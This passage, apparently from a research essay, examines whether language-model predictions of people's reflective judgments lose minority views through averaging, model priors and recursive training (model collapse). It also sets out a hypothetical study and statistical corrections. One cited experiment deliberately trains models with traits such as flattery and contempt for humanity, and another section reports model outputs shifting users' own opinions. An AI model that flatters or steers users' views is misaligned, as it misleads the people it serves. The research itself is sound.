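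Chance doesn't change the objectors' share on average, so their expected share stays at 2% however long the loop runs. But the loop settles only when one view fills all 100 places. For the average to stay at 2%, the objectors must take over in 2% of runs and disappear in the other 98%. They often disappear early, within five rounds in slightly more than half of runs and within ten rounds in about 70%, even though nobody has argued against them.

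Diversity can be measured as the probability that two opinions picked at random from a round differ. One time in 100, both picks land on the same opinion and can't differ. Otherwise, they are independent draws from the previous round's shares, so they are as likely to differ as two picks from that round. Expected diversity therefore falls by 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds. The expected variance of the ratings falls at the same rate.

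Resampling reduces diversity more slowly when there are more opinions. With 10,000 opinions, expected diversity falls by only 0.01% a round. With 100, it would take about 300 rounds to produce the 95% fall in variance seen in the residents' predicted ratings. If a developer has retrained a predictor five times, resampling can't explain a fall of that size, though five rounds are enough to lose the two objectors.

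### Why the spread shrinks even with an unbiased estimate

A predictor usually fits a smooth distribution to its data instead of copying a list. In the simplest case, the developer fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to 100 ratings, draws 100 new ratings from it, fits another curve to those and repeats the process. If each fit uses the unbiased estimate of the variance, whose errors average out to zero, the expected variance never changes, but the variance in any one run still tends to zero.

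This happens because the errors multiply. If one estimate is 50% too high and the next is 50% too low, the variance ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. With 100 ratings, the errors are typically around 14%, and the variance in a typical run falls by about 1% a round. The average variance across runs stays up because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. The mean also wanders, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous mean and nothing corrects the error.

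In the original model-collapse paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, training each generation on text that the previous one had produced from Wikipedia articles. Later generations produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced, so the loop added errors as well as removing variety.

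Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations and so favours common text from the start. Their experiment therefore tested more than the effect of chance. A developer who trains on each resident's single most likely rating would introduce a similar bias.

### Keeping the original judgments

Both derivations assume that the developer discards the old data every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that it is more realistic to assume data accumulate, with each round's output added to everything collected before. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the text accumulated.

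They also proved a version of this for linear regression, in which each model supplies the labels for the next. This setup resembles the residents' case, where the people are real and only their ratings come from a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that model outputs can return to datasets as annotations.

The bell-curve example shows why accumulation helps. If every batch has 100 ratings, the second batch makes up half of the data, the third makes up a third and the tenth a tenth. Each batch's random error therefore moves the fitted mean by a smaller fraction than the last one did. Measured in units of the first batch's squared error, the total is:

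1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

Under replacement, each term is 1, so the total grows without bound. If the true variance is 9, the mean of 100 real ratings has a standard error of 0.30. Accumulation raises this to at most 0.38, no matter how many rounds follow, while replacement raises it to 3.0 after 100 rounds.

Accumulation also limits the loss of spread. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proved that, in the same kind of loop, the expected variance is lower than the true variance by exactly the squared standard error of the mean. If the developer starts with 100 real ratings, the shortfall never exceeds 2% of the true variance.

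The two objectors would also be fairly safe. Their share can't reach zero because their original opinions stay in the pool, and it typically ends within about one percentage point of 2%. But if the first 100 opinions happened to include no objectors, accumulating predictions would never add any.

More complicated models can lose small features even when their average error stays under control. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the loop on an image model trained on photographs of faces. With accumulation, its error rose much more slowly than with replacement, but the faces still became less varied. They still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. An objection from 2% of residents is more like the glasses than like gender, so it could disappear too.

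### How much real data is enough

Keeping the original data does not always prevent model collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the data most probable. They proved that accumulating data prevents collapse if the model's probabilities change smoothly with its settings, its possible outputs stay the same, and each round has enough samples. They also constructed models that break these conditions. In one case, the first model fits the real data very well, but the second has a substantial chance of fitting badly, even though the original data are still in the training set.

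The positive result also assumes that each model's output is a random sample from its distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a developer keeps only a best guess for each resident.

Turgeman and Tirer studied training in which each round adds some new real data that the developer can't tell from the model's output. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of all the data so far. The fitted distribution converges on the true one if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit. With equal batches and 5% real data, the sum is roughly 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 5% is eventually enough. If the real share shrinks in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum stays finite and some error remains permanently.

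However, recovery slows down once more than half of each batch is synthetic. With 5% real data, the paper's equations imply that halving the squared error of the mean takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The theorem can therefore reassure a developer about the distant future, but not much about the next three versions of a predictor.

It also leaves out model priors, which the previous section showed to be a large source of error. Suppose each predictor moves every rating a tenth of the way towards a default of 7, and its output replaces the old data. After 20 rounds, only 12% of the original standard deviation remains. If 5% of each round's data are instead fresh real ratings, the average settles about two thirds of the way from the residents' true mean to 7. With 50% real ratings, it settles only 9% of the way. So a pull that is hardly noticeable in one round can dominate the result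 when real data are scarce.

For predicted reflective judgments, the "real" data have to be judgments people made after reflecting. Adding immediate ratings, which are easier to collect, would preserve the spread but also bring back the mistakes that reflection had corrected.

Researchers still disagree about how well accumulation works, partly because they define collapse differently. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work claiming that accumulation only delays collapse and that mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts an error as collapse if it is significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given, so a bounded but permanent error can qualify. Both definitions concern average error,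 which might barely change if a model lost the objectors.

### Larger models and models that share data

Most early experiments used very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. Each model was trained for three rounds, on a billion tokens (word fragments) of its own output per round. The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text prompted the output. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In a control run, one round on real text from the models' second training stage raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so extra training alone doesn't explain the decline.

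These losses are modest, and lost variety doesn't clearly explain them. Nakamura and colleagues measured how similar the generated texts were and found no consistent relationship between diversity and benchmark scores. A developer therefore can't use stable scores as a sign that minority views have survived.

Some evidence suggests that harm to particular groups can appear before general performance declines. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well models identified men's and women's occupations from short biographies. The gap between the sexes stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points with repeated training on human-written text. With synthetic text, it reached about 14 to 20 points, and it generally grew before scores on a standard knowledge test fell significantly.

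Models from different companies can also end up training on each other's output, because it appears on the same internet that supplies their training data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora. Their theory and experiments show that a model can benefit by learning from another's private data through its output, but that the models also become more alike on the tasks they share.

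For the residents, a predictor with no data about early shifts could therefore pick up the cleaners' objection from a competitor's predictions. But agreement between predictors would be even weaker evidence than it was in the Shin-Kori simulations, where the six models produced their forecasts separately. If predictors were trained on one another's forecasts, some of their agreement would come from copying.

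### Selecting judgments that look reflective

When developers train on a model's outputs, they usually keep only the better ones. A developer who wants reflective judgments might have a language model select those that weigh both sides, express uncertainty and keep a calm tone.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In each round, a model produces several candidates, a selector picks one, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win, and the next model trains on the winners. With many candidates to choose from, each round multiplies the odds of one answer against another by *e* raised to the difference in their scores. After *t* rounds:

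New odds = old odds × e^(*t* × score gap)

This is the preference-tuning formula from the previous section, with β equal to 1/*t*, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Suppose the selector picks a balanced answer over a blunt one only 55% of the time, a score gap of 0.2. If the two kinds start out equally common, balanced answers make up 98% of the output after 20 rounds. Suppose instead that only the two cleaners give a blunt answer ("I couldn't get to work") and the other 98 residents give balanced ones. The cleaners' share then falls from 2% to about 0.04%. The selector does not score positions on congestion charges, and it removes the cleaners' objection only because people with a decisive problem have less reason to sound torn.

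An experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows the same kind of side effect. They trained an image model on ten types of object and kept the images that a separate program classified most confidently, whatever the type. Over ten rounds, the mix of types grew more uneven because the program was more confident about some types than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal.

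Selection doesn't always remove disagreement. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop converges on the highest-scoring answers the first model could produce, and that these answers keep their original relative proportions. If supporters and opponents of the charge sounded equally reflective, an ideal loop would preserve the balance between them. A selector might also reward something useful, such as getting the facts about the shops right, and the loop would then remove mistakes.

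### Experiments on opinions and traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on beliefs, in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, then trained each successive model on the previous one's output. Most traits stayed constant or faded. When the training data were documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in training. Superstitious optimism increased when the first model was trained on 24 examples but almost disappeared when it was trained on 26.

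Each of these cycles restarted from the original model, so when a trait faded, the model was returning to its default behaviour. A prior can therefore outweigh the data. Traits commonly grew only when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model and rewarded the latest version's answers over the original's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this growth.

They measured the average strength of a trait, which can change without any narrowing. In the preference-training runs, the models' responses at first became less predictable as the trait grew stronger, so a developer who watched only for falling diversity would have missed the shift.

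Opinions can also converge without any training. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), *LLM Web Dynamics*, tested three models from American, Chinese and French companies with a shared pool of 20 cryptocurrency posts, divided almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each round, each model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. After 60 rounds, all three wrote nearly the same sentence, which predicted continued mainstream adoption despite volatility and security concerns.

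The 20 original posts were still in the pool but made up only a tenth of it. Accumulation therefore didn't keep the models' opinions apart, although the instruction to write one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects may have encouraged a bland summary. The experiment covered only one topic and three small models, so it shows that such convergence can happen, but not how often.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-ended conversations between three copies of a model. Over 1,000 rounds, the vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it had started, and separate conversations remained similar to one another. None of 13 remedies, including mixing models from different companies, reliably restored variety. Reddit discussions between people, matched by topic and length, were more varied. The models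 received no new information, so some repetition is unsurprising. Even so, a developer who finds narrow output after several rounds of training has to check how much of the narrowing occurs within a single conversation.

None of these experiments trained models on predicted reflective judgments, and no published study appears to have done so. The theory shows which way a feedback loop would push such judgments under particular assumptions, but nobody has measured how fast the judgments would shift.

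### What repeated runs and further rounds can reveal

A developer can run the same loop several times from the same starting data and compare the results. The possible causes predict different patterns.

| Cause | Repeated runs | Further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling | End in different places | Narrowing continues until one view remains |
| Model prior | End near the model's default | Movement continues until it reaches the default |
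| Selector | End at the answers it rewards | Movement continues until the remaining answers score equally |
| Reasons | End together if the reasons are decisive | No change once the predictor has taken the reasons into account |

With pure resampling, the variance lost within each run becomes variance between the runs' means. If the average variance within runs falls from 9 to 8.1, the means should have a variance of 0.9. The residents' predicted ratings lost about 7.4 of their 7.8 points of variance. If chance had caused this, the means of repeated runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so one run might cluster at 3 and another at 9. Several runs that all clustered at 7 would show that chance wasn't the main cause.

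This comparison can miss losses from the original sample. If the developer's first 100 judgments left out the cleaners by chance, every run would leave them out. Runs would also agree if the developer always took the model's most likely answer, because there would be no randomness to make them differ. The developer would have to draw a new sample of people as well as restart the loop.

A selector doesn't always lead to a single endpoint either. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled users who pick the outputs they like and gradually come to like what the model produces. Without outside data, an answer with a large enough initial advantage takes over, so different starting points can lead to different answers. Adding enough real data brings every run to the same endpoint, so agreement between runs can also be a sign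 that real judgments are constraining the loop. Different endpoints don't prove that disagreement survived. When Kong and colleagues trained a model to be more diverse, separate conversations diverged, but only because each had degenerated into its own repetitive text, much of it nonsense.

As in the simulated discussions, a single endpoint could come from a model's prior or a decisive reason, and real reflection can have several endpoints.

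Further training rounds provide a different test. If judgments keep moving with every round while the considerations stay the same, reasons can't explain the later movement. Four reports from the neighbouring city raised the sceptic's probability that the shops would keep their customers from 0.1 to 0.9. If a second predictor learns from this result and shows him the same four reports, he should stay at 0.9. But if it treats 0.9 as what he believed before reading anything, it will multiply his odds by 81 again and move him to 0.999. The reports are real and relevant, but the loop has counted each one twice.

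The developer has to make sure the considerations stay the same. If the early-morning exemption first appears in later predictors' output, further change may be justified.

Movement that stops is much weaker evidence for reasons, because artificial narrowing can stop too. If a second predictor has the same information and trains on the earlier group averages for drivers and non-drivers, it will reproduce them exactly. All of the narrowing is artificial and happened in the first round. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also finds in theory that generations of learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of degenerating.

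### When the people used as a check have been influenced

All the results about real data assume that people's judgments are independent of the model, which becomes doubtful once people use it. Conversations with language models changed participants' views in DeliberationBench and in the conspiracy studies described earlier. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant later shifted their own opinions on the subject, and other research in which AI assistance made people's work more alike. Wei and colleagues assumed the size of the drift in their model rather than measuring it, so these studies are evidence of the direction of influence but not of its strength over many rounds.

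Suppose the residents would average 6 after reflecting on their own, but the model predicts 7. If using the model moves people 40% of the way towards its prediction, they will report an average of 6.4. The developer will measure an error of 0.6 when the true error is 1, and the model will look more accurate as its influence grows. If the developer then adds these ratings to the training data as new human judgments, those ratings will pull the average back towards 6 only 60% as strongly as independent ratings would. A dataset with 10% of its ratings from these residents would correct the average about as well as one with 6% from people who had never used the model.

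The influence may still be legitimate. If a resident changes her mind because she learned about the early-morning exemption from the model, her new rating is a real reflective judgment and belongs in the data. But it can't confirm the model's prediction of what she would have concluded without the model's influence.

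## A study that could tell the causes apart

Nobody appears to have run a single study that separates all these causes, so the study described here and its results are hypothetical. It again uses the congestion charge, in a city large enough to recruit several thousand residents. Residents reflect in different ways, models predict their final ratings in advance, and researchers change one factor in the predictions at a time.

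### Four groups of residents

Every resident rates the charge from 0 to 10, lists the considerations that matter most to them, and rates it again a week later. Researchers randomly assign residents to one of four groups for the week between the surveys:

- **Re-asking:** residents receive nothing.
- **Solitary reflection:** residents spend an hour thinking and writing about the charge, with no new material.
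- **Balanced considerations:** residents do the same after reading a briefing that covers the neighbouring city's results and the hospital cleaners' objection.
- **Discussion:** residents read the briefing and discuss it in small moderated groups.

Each group adds one factor to the group before it, so comparing consecutive groups shows the effect of thinking, then of information, then of other people.

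The group that only reads the briefing also makes the comparison with models fairer. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that their models received only a briefing, while the real voters also had moderated discussions and sessions with experts, which may explain some of the mismatch. The study should also follow individuals throughout. Jang and colleagues could compare only the overall results of the Shin-Kori panel's later surveys, because the organisers had not released individual answers.

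Residents give each rating twice, a few days apart, so that researchers can tell whether residents really disagree less or each resident is just answering more consistently. Another survey several months later shows whether the change lasts.

### What the models predict

Before the second survey, models from several companies predict how each resident would rate the charge after each of the four treatments. Researchers record these predictions before they see any results, so that nobody can pick a prompt because its predictions happened to match. Each prediction gives a probability for every possible rating, such as 20% for a 6 and 50% for a 7.

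Every model makes its predictions with the briefing, without it, and with an irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text is necessary because even articles about pasta and chess moved Wali and Tayyab's personas.

The researchers also swap starting views, giving a model the retired driver's age, job and car but the student cyclist's first rating and reasons. If the prediction changes to match the cyclist's views, the model is using what residents think. If it hardly changes, the model may be relying on a stereotype of retired drivers or giving everyone the same default prediction.

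Finally, the researchers repeat the predictions with different random seeds and train several generations of successors. They train some successors only on earlier predictions, and others also on reflective ratings from new residents in each round. They test every generation on a separate group of residents whose answers are never used in training.

### What each cause would look like

The table takes one cause at a time. Where the cause lies in people, it assumes that the model has foreseen the effect correctly.

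| Cause of narrowing | Groups of people | Briefing withheld or replaced | Starting views swapped | New samples, seeds or rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careful answers | All four groups narrow alike | No effect | Predictions follow the new view | No effect |
| Reasons | Readers narrow more than the re-asking group | Less narrowing | Predictions follow the new view, unless the evidence is decisive | No effect |
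| Conformity | Only the discussion group narrows further | Little effect | Predictions follow the new view part of the way | No effect |
| Averaging | People vary more than the predictions | Still too narrow | Predictions follow the new view | No effect, but draws from full distributions restore the spread |
| Model prior | People vary more than the predictions | Same endpoint | Same endpoint | Same endpoint, and closer to it each round |
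| Small human sample | Large groups contain views that the predictions lack | Views still missing | Predictions follow the new view | Different views go missing from different samples |
| Feedback loop | People vary more than the predictions | Still too narrow | Predictions follow the new view less each round | Narrowing grows each round, and fresh human ratings slow it |

Each column, taken alone, fits more than one cause. If readers converge more than the re-asking group, they may have found the reasons convincing, but a slanted briefing could also have caused this. If the discussion group converges even more, its members may have heard new arguments or conformed.

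Withholding the briefing can also mislead researchers. A prediction that stays the same without it could come from a model prior, or from information about the neighbouring city's trial in the training data. Researchers could check by giving the model a false briefing in which the trial went badly. Deceiving residents this way would be wrong, so the check is suitable only for models.

If everyone gets the same rating after starting views are swapped, the cause could be decisive evidence or a model prior. Removing the decisive evidence from the briefing as well separates the two, because the shared rating should disappear if the evidence produced it and remain if it is only the model's default. Repeating the predictions with new seeds can't separate these causes or detect averaging. Narrowing that stops after one round of training could also come from either reasons or averaging.

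Even a match between the predictions and people's views can be a coincidence, if readers happen to settle near the model's default answer. The study therefore needs many questions, including some on which the researchers expect reflection to increase disagreement.

### Dividing a 60% fall in variance

Suppose residents' first ratings have a variance of 9.0. The variance falls to 8.4 in the re-asking group and to 7.2 among residents who read the briefing. The predictions for those readers have a variance of 3.6.

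| Step | Variance | Fall, as a share of the original 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 9.0 | |
| After re-asking | 8.4 | 7 points |
| After reading and reflecting | 7.2 | 13 points |
| Predicted after reading and reflecting | 3.6 | 40 points |

The predictions have 60% less variance than the first ratings. Re-asking accounts for about 7 of those 60 points and reflection for 13. The remaining 40 points appear only in the predictions. This breakdown assumes that repetition had the same effect on the readers as on the re-asking group, which is reasonable because people were randomly assigned.

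The 13 points aren't automatically reason-driven convergence, because some of the fall may come from steadier answers, which the repeated ratings would reveal.

The 40 points don't prove that the model has a strong prior, either. If a calibrated model explains half of the variance in readers' final ratings, its single best guesses would have a variance of exactly 3.6, and draws from its full distributions would have the full variance of 7.2. If the draws also have a variance near 3.6, the model is overconfident or has pulled its predictions for residents towards a default.

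Suppose the predicted variance for the re-asking group is 4.2, half of the real 8.4. The model then predicts that reading will lower the variance from 4.2 to 3.6, a fall of 14%, which matches the fall from 8.4 to 7.2 among people. It has understated how much people differ but correctly predicted the proportional effect of reflection. If the predicted variance is instead 3.6 for both groups, the model has predicted that reflection has no effect on the spread, even though its predictions look much more "reflective" than the first ratings.

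### How many people the study needs

The difference between 8.4 and 7.2 is hard to detect. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / [ln(8.4 / 7.2)]² ≈ 1,300

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The four groups would need about 5,200 people in total, or 1,300 each. Even then, the estimate of reflection's contribution would be imprecise. A measured contribution of 13 points would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 22.

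The bell-curve assumption probably overstates the number of people needed. Ratings with a variance near 9 must be spread across most of a scale from 0 to 10, and flatter distributions give more precise estimates of variance. If the ratings had the same shape as the 100 immediate ratings in the original example, about 600 people per group would be enough.

The calculation also doesn't account for the same people answering both surveys. Using their first ratings would help only a little, because people's answers change so much between surveys. The rank correlations in Goyal and colleagues' control groups correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.45 and 0.57 if ratings follow a bell curve. Adjusting for the first ratings would then reduce the required sample by only 4 to 10%. Comparing how much each group's variance changed would instead increase the required sample by 35 to 60%, because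 chance differences in the first survey would add to those in the second.

A real effect might also be much smaller than the one in this example. If reflection lowered variance by only 4% compared with re-asking, the study would need about 19,000 people per group under the bell-curve assumption. Pooling many questions would help estimate an average effect, but researchers would learn less about any one question.

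Artificial narrowing of this size is much easier to detect. The same formula gives a sample of about 65 people for distinguishing 3.6 from 7.2. A developer could therefore find out that predictions are too narrow with a much smaller study than it would need to establish that reflection itself brings people together.

### Scoring whole distributions

Judging a model by its single best guesses rewards the averaging that removes variety. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by judging the whole predicted distribution against what a person actually answered. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) defines it, the score is:

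CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

Here F(x) is the predicted chance that the rating is x or lower, and y is the actual rating. The second term is 1 when y is x or lower and 0 otherwise. For whole-number ratings, the corresponding formula in *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a page of the scoringrules software documentation, adds up the squared differences at each point on the scale. Lower scores are better.

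Suppose a resident is equally likely to finish at 6 or 8. A model that predicts exactly 7 scores 1 whichever happens. A model that states the uncertainty correctly, giving each outcome a 50% chance, gets a better (lower) score of 0.5, because its cumulative probability is off by 0.5 at both 6 and 7 and matches the result everywhere else (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5).

The score is also strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). A developer who selects models by this score therefore has no incentive to narrow the models' predictions.

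However, moderate narrowing can worsen the score only slightly. If final ratings follow a bell curve with a variance of 7.2, predicting that distribution gives an average score of 1.51. Predicting the mean with certainty gives 2.14, but predicting a distribution with half the true variance gives 1.55, only 2.5% worse than the correct distribution. Leaving out a minority worsens the score even less. If 98% of residents finish at 7 and 2% at 0, the correct distribution scores 0.137 on average, while predicting 7 for everyone scores 0.140. A developer who looked only at average scores could easily mistake such a difference for chance, so the study also needs to compare the predicted and actual spread directly and count the people at each position.

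### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

If only a few residents can reflect, their ratings can still correct a large set of predictions. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For an average rating, the calculation is:

Corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) in the human sample

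Suppose a model predicts an average rating of 7.0 for a city's 10,000 residents. A random 200 of them read the briefing and reflect. Their ratings average 6.2, but the model predicted an average of 6.9 for those same people. The correction is −0.7, so the estimate for the city is 6.3. The method works even if the model is biased, because the human sample measures the bias.

The same method can correct the whole histogram by estimating the share of residents at or below each rating. If the model predicts that nobody will finish at 4 or below, but 30 of the 200 residents do, the corrected share is 15%.

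More accurate predictions add more precision. When the set of predictions is large and well scaled, a human sample of n people gives about the same precision as n / (1 − R²) people would without predictions, where R² is the share of the variance that the model explains. If R² is 0.15, the 200 residents give the precision of about 235. In the histogram example, the model predicts the same answer for everyone, so the estimate is no more precise than one from the 200 residents alone, which is 15%, give or take 5 points.

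Opinions are hard to predict, so the gains are usually modest. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. For estimating averages, predictions from models trained on earlier human answers helped as much as adding 7 to 12% more respondents, while predictions from the best language models helped as much as adding less than 3%. With a 3% gain, 200 reflective ratings would be as informative as 206. By contrast, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed only 189 human-labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, because computers recognise galaxies much better than they predict opinions.

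Language models may be more useful on new questions that have no earlier answers to learn from, such as reflective judgments about a new proposal. In Wei and Zhu's test on people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini predicted roughly as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers, although self-rated health is easier to predict than most opinions.

The basic method assumes that the people who reflect come from the same population as the people whose answers the model predicts. If early-shift workers can't take part, their absence will bias the correction, and more predictions won't help. The method also assumes that the model hasn't learned from the answers researchers use to correct it. If it has, its errors will look too small. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the model on some residents' answers, correcting it with the others', and then swapping the two sets.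 A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much weight the predictions receive, so that poor ones do little harm.

Prediction-powered inference corrects estimates for the population, such as averages and shares, but not each person's predicted rating. A developer might learn that 15% of the city would remain opposed without learning which of the 10,000 predictions are wrong. Training the next model on the uncorrected predictions would still lead it to predict that nobody objects.

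### Following the objections

To find out what happened to a minority, researchers have to follow both the people and their reasons. If 2% of residents begin as committed objectors, a group of 1,300 will contain about 26 of them. Researchers should recruit extra early-shift workers so that a few absences don't decide the result, then give those workers less weight when calculating citywide figures.

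After the second survey, researchers ask each objector what happened to their original objection. It may have been answered, outweighed, left unanswered or never raised. Only in the first two cases did the objector change their mind in response to reasons. The model should predict what happened to the objection as well as the rating.

If the city is considering schemes with and without the early exemption, researchers can test the connection directly by describing one scheme to half of the early-shift workers and the other to the rest. Suppose the average final rating is 6 among workers told about the scheme with the exemption and 1 among those told about the scheme without it. A model that predicts 7 for both groups has left out the workers' objection rather than predicted that the exemption would answer it.

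The same record helps to interpret larger changes. If many opponents become supporters and say the evidence about shops persuaded them, residents in the experiment who didn't see that evidence should have changed their views less. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so their explanations can support the experimental comparison but can't replace it.

### What a human panel cannot check

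The study tests predictions against the judgments of people who have reflected for a week at most, while a person might reconsider a moral question over many years. Opinions can also return to where they started, as most did within ten months of America in One Room. A model that correctly predicts participants' judgments at the end of the week may therefore be wrong about what they will think over the following year.

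Someone also has to choose the procedure. *DeliberationBench*, which uses deliberative polls to judge how models influence people, concedes that experts can't select briefing material from a "view from nowhere". It also notes that deliberative polling has its roots in Western liberal democracy and may assume ideals that communitarian or Confucian traditions don't share. A community might prefer that residents consult their families or elders instead of strangers. Researchers could add groups that use such procedures. If residents reach different conclusions under different procedures, the study can measure the difference but can't determine which conclusion should count.

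Panel results can also go out of date. DeliberationBench left out questions on immigration because the relevant information had changed since the most recent poll. The neighbouring city's results might likewise change after three years, and a model would then be wrong to keep reproducing an earlier panel's conclusions.

A model could have a better influence on people's views than the panel did, for example by supplying a fact that the briefing left out. DeliberationBench therefore does not recommend training models to match the polls, and suggests investigating large differences individually. But a developer could misuse this point to excuse any error. If the model predicts 8 and the panel finishes at 6, the developer can always claim that residents would reach 8 if they reflected for longer.

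Researchers can test part of that claim by asking the model which consideration would move residents from 6 to 8, then presenting that consideration to a new group. If the new group stays at 6, the model's explanation has failed. If it moves to 8, the original panel had missed something that matters to residents. However, no panel can check a prediction about people who know every relevant fact and reason without error, because no such people exist. If a model keeps predicting correctly as panels reflect for longer, that is some reason to trust it a little further. But in formal models of opinion change, opinions can converge for a long time and then separate, so the trend might not continue.

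### What developers can do in the meantime

A developer who can't run the full study can at least keep people's original judgments beside the predicted ones. Each record should include the first rating and the reasons for it, the full predicted distribution, the model version, the briefing, and the length of reflection the prediction assumes. If later evidence shows that a model left out the cleaners' objection, the developer can remove its predictions and start again from what residents said.

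Storing the extra data costs little, but keeping it creates two problems. The original ratings still contain mistakes, such as the false fear about shops, so the developer has to decide which ratings to train on for each purpose. A record that links an unusual objection to a job and a shift could also identify one of the two cleaners, so the developer needs stronger privacy protection than a table of predicted ratings would require.

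The developer can also pay for a small panel. If a weekend of reflection cost $300 per resident, the 65 people needed to detect the large discrepancy in the example would cost about $20,000, compared with $390,000 for a group of 1,300. The small panel could show that predictions are much too narrow overall, but it would have only a 73% chance of including anyone from a 2% minority. Some of the budget should therefore go towards finding people whom the proposal affects in unusual ways.

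A developer can use past errors to decide where to spend the rest of the budget. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier pairs of human and model answers to predict which new questions will need the most human answers. This would save money on questions that resemble past ones, though it could miss a new kind of failure.

When developers use predictions to estimate public opinion, they can report the result from people alone beside the corrected one, as Wei and Zhu suggest. When they use predictions as training data, they should keep any that haven't passed a human check out of the next model's training set. Wali and Tayyab warn that the stereotypes in such outputs could otherwise perpetuate themselves. This caution reduces the amount of data and slows releases. Developers also have to recruit a new panel for each generation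 of the model, preferably from people who haven't already discussed the question with an earlier model.
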